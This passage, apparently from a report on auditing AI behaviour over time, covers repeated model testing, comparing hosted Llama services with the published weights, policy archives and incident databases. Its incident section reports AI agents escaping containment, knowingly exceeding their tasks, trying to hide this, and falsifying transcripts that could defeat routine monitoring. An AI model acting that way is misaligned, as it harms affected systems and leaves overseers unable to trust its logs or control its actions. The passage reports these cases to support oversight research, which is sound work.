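An outsider can also create a record by asking a live model the same questions at regular intervals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime seemed to fall from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The share of the programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

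Both results turned out to be misleading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that couldn't do the task would have scored 100 per cent by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, the fall was smaller, from 84 to 51 per cent. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These stopped the code from running when someone copied the whole answer, but the code inside was often fine.

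Chen and colleagues correctly detected that GPT-4 had changed within three months under the same name, but they couldn't establish why. They found that the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which partly accounts for its lower score on prime numbers. That is another change in behaviour, though, and only OpenAI knew what it had altered to cause it.

A fixed reference makes such tests more informative. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 services that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights of these models, the researchers could run the originals themselves and compare the answers statistically. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the services gave answers that differed measurably from the original's. A service might have compressed the model to save money, trained it further, or made a mistake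 in setting it up, and the test couldn't distinguish between these. When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

Repeated tests also have to start early, because nobody can query a version of a model after its developer withdraws it. A researcher who thinks of a new question in June has no answer from a withdrawn March version for comparison.

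### Archives and incident databases

Published documents are easier to preserve than behaviour because anyone can save a copy. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes an archive of the Australian agencies' AI statements. Software downloads each statement, stores it, and marks every difference from the previous copy. The method comes from researchers who track changes in websites' privacy policies. It can produce false alarms, for example when an agency redesigns its website, and miss statements when a site blocks the software.

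The same method would work for system cards and safety policies. For example, a copy of the Fable 5 card from the day of release would show the wording of the footnote that Anthropic later removed. It wouldn't show why Anthropic removed it, which might have been to correct a mistake, follow legal advice, or match new results.

Incident databases collect reports from many sources, and the OECD runs one that monitors the news. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is dated 31 July, and the site marks its summary as AI-generated. Wijk and colleagues published their findings almost four weeks later, so anyone who relied on the July entry would have had only an early version of events. Such entries also lack the agents' logs, which investigators often need to find the cause, as Ezell and colleagues point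 out.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree. No agent in these cases effectively erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case suggest that routine monitoring may not remain sufficient.

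Databases are better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing whether it is becoming more common. A chart of OpenAI's 19 cases would peak in September and October 2026 if arranged by publication date, but in May and June if arranged by date of occurrence. OpenAI may have found more cases from May and June only because it searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many runs OpenAI searched from each month.

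Cases are also easy to confuse. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of several companies' models produced a separate set of 19 events, and OpenAI reports that only two involved one of its models. Someone compiling cases carelessly could merge the two lists or count some events twice.

Outsiders could have built a useful record of the hiring tool with one employer's help. Suppose a university had written 160 job applications, half of them from people over fifty, and had the employer run them through the tool every month. At the rates assumed earlier, the tool would have recommended about 32 of the 80 older applicants in August 2029 and about 16 in October, with no change for the younger ones. The university would have caught the problem within weeks, while the old logs still existed and the tool was still in use. It would have needed the company's own list of changes to learn whether the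 cause was a new base model, a filter or a line in the instructions.
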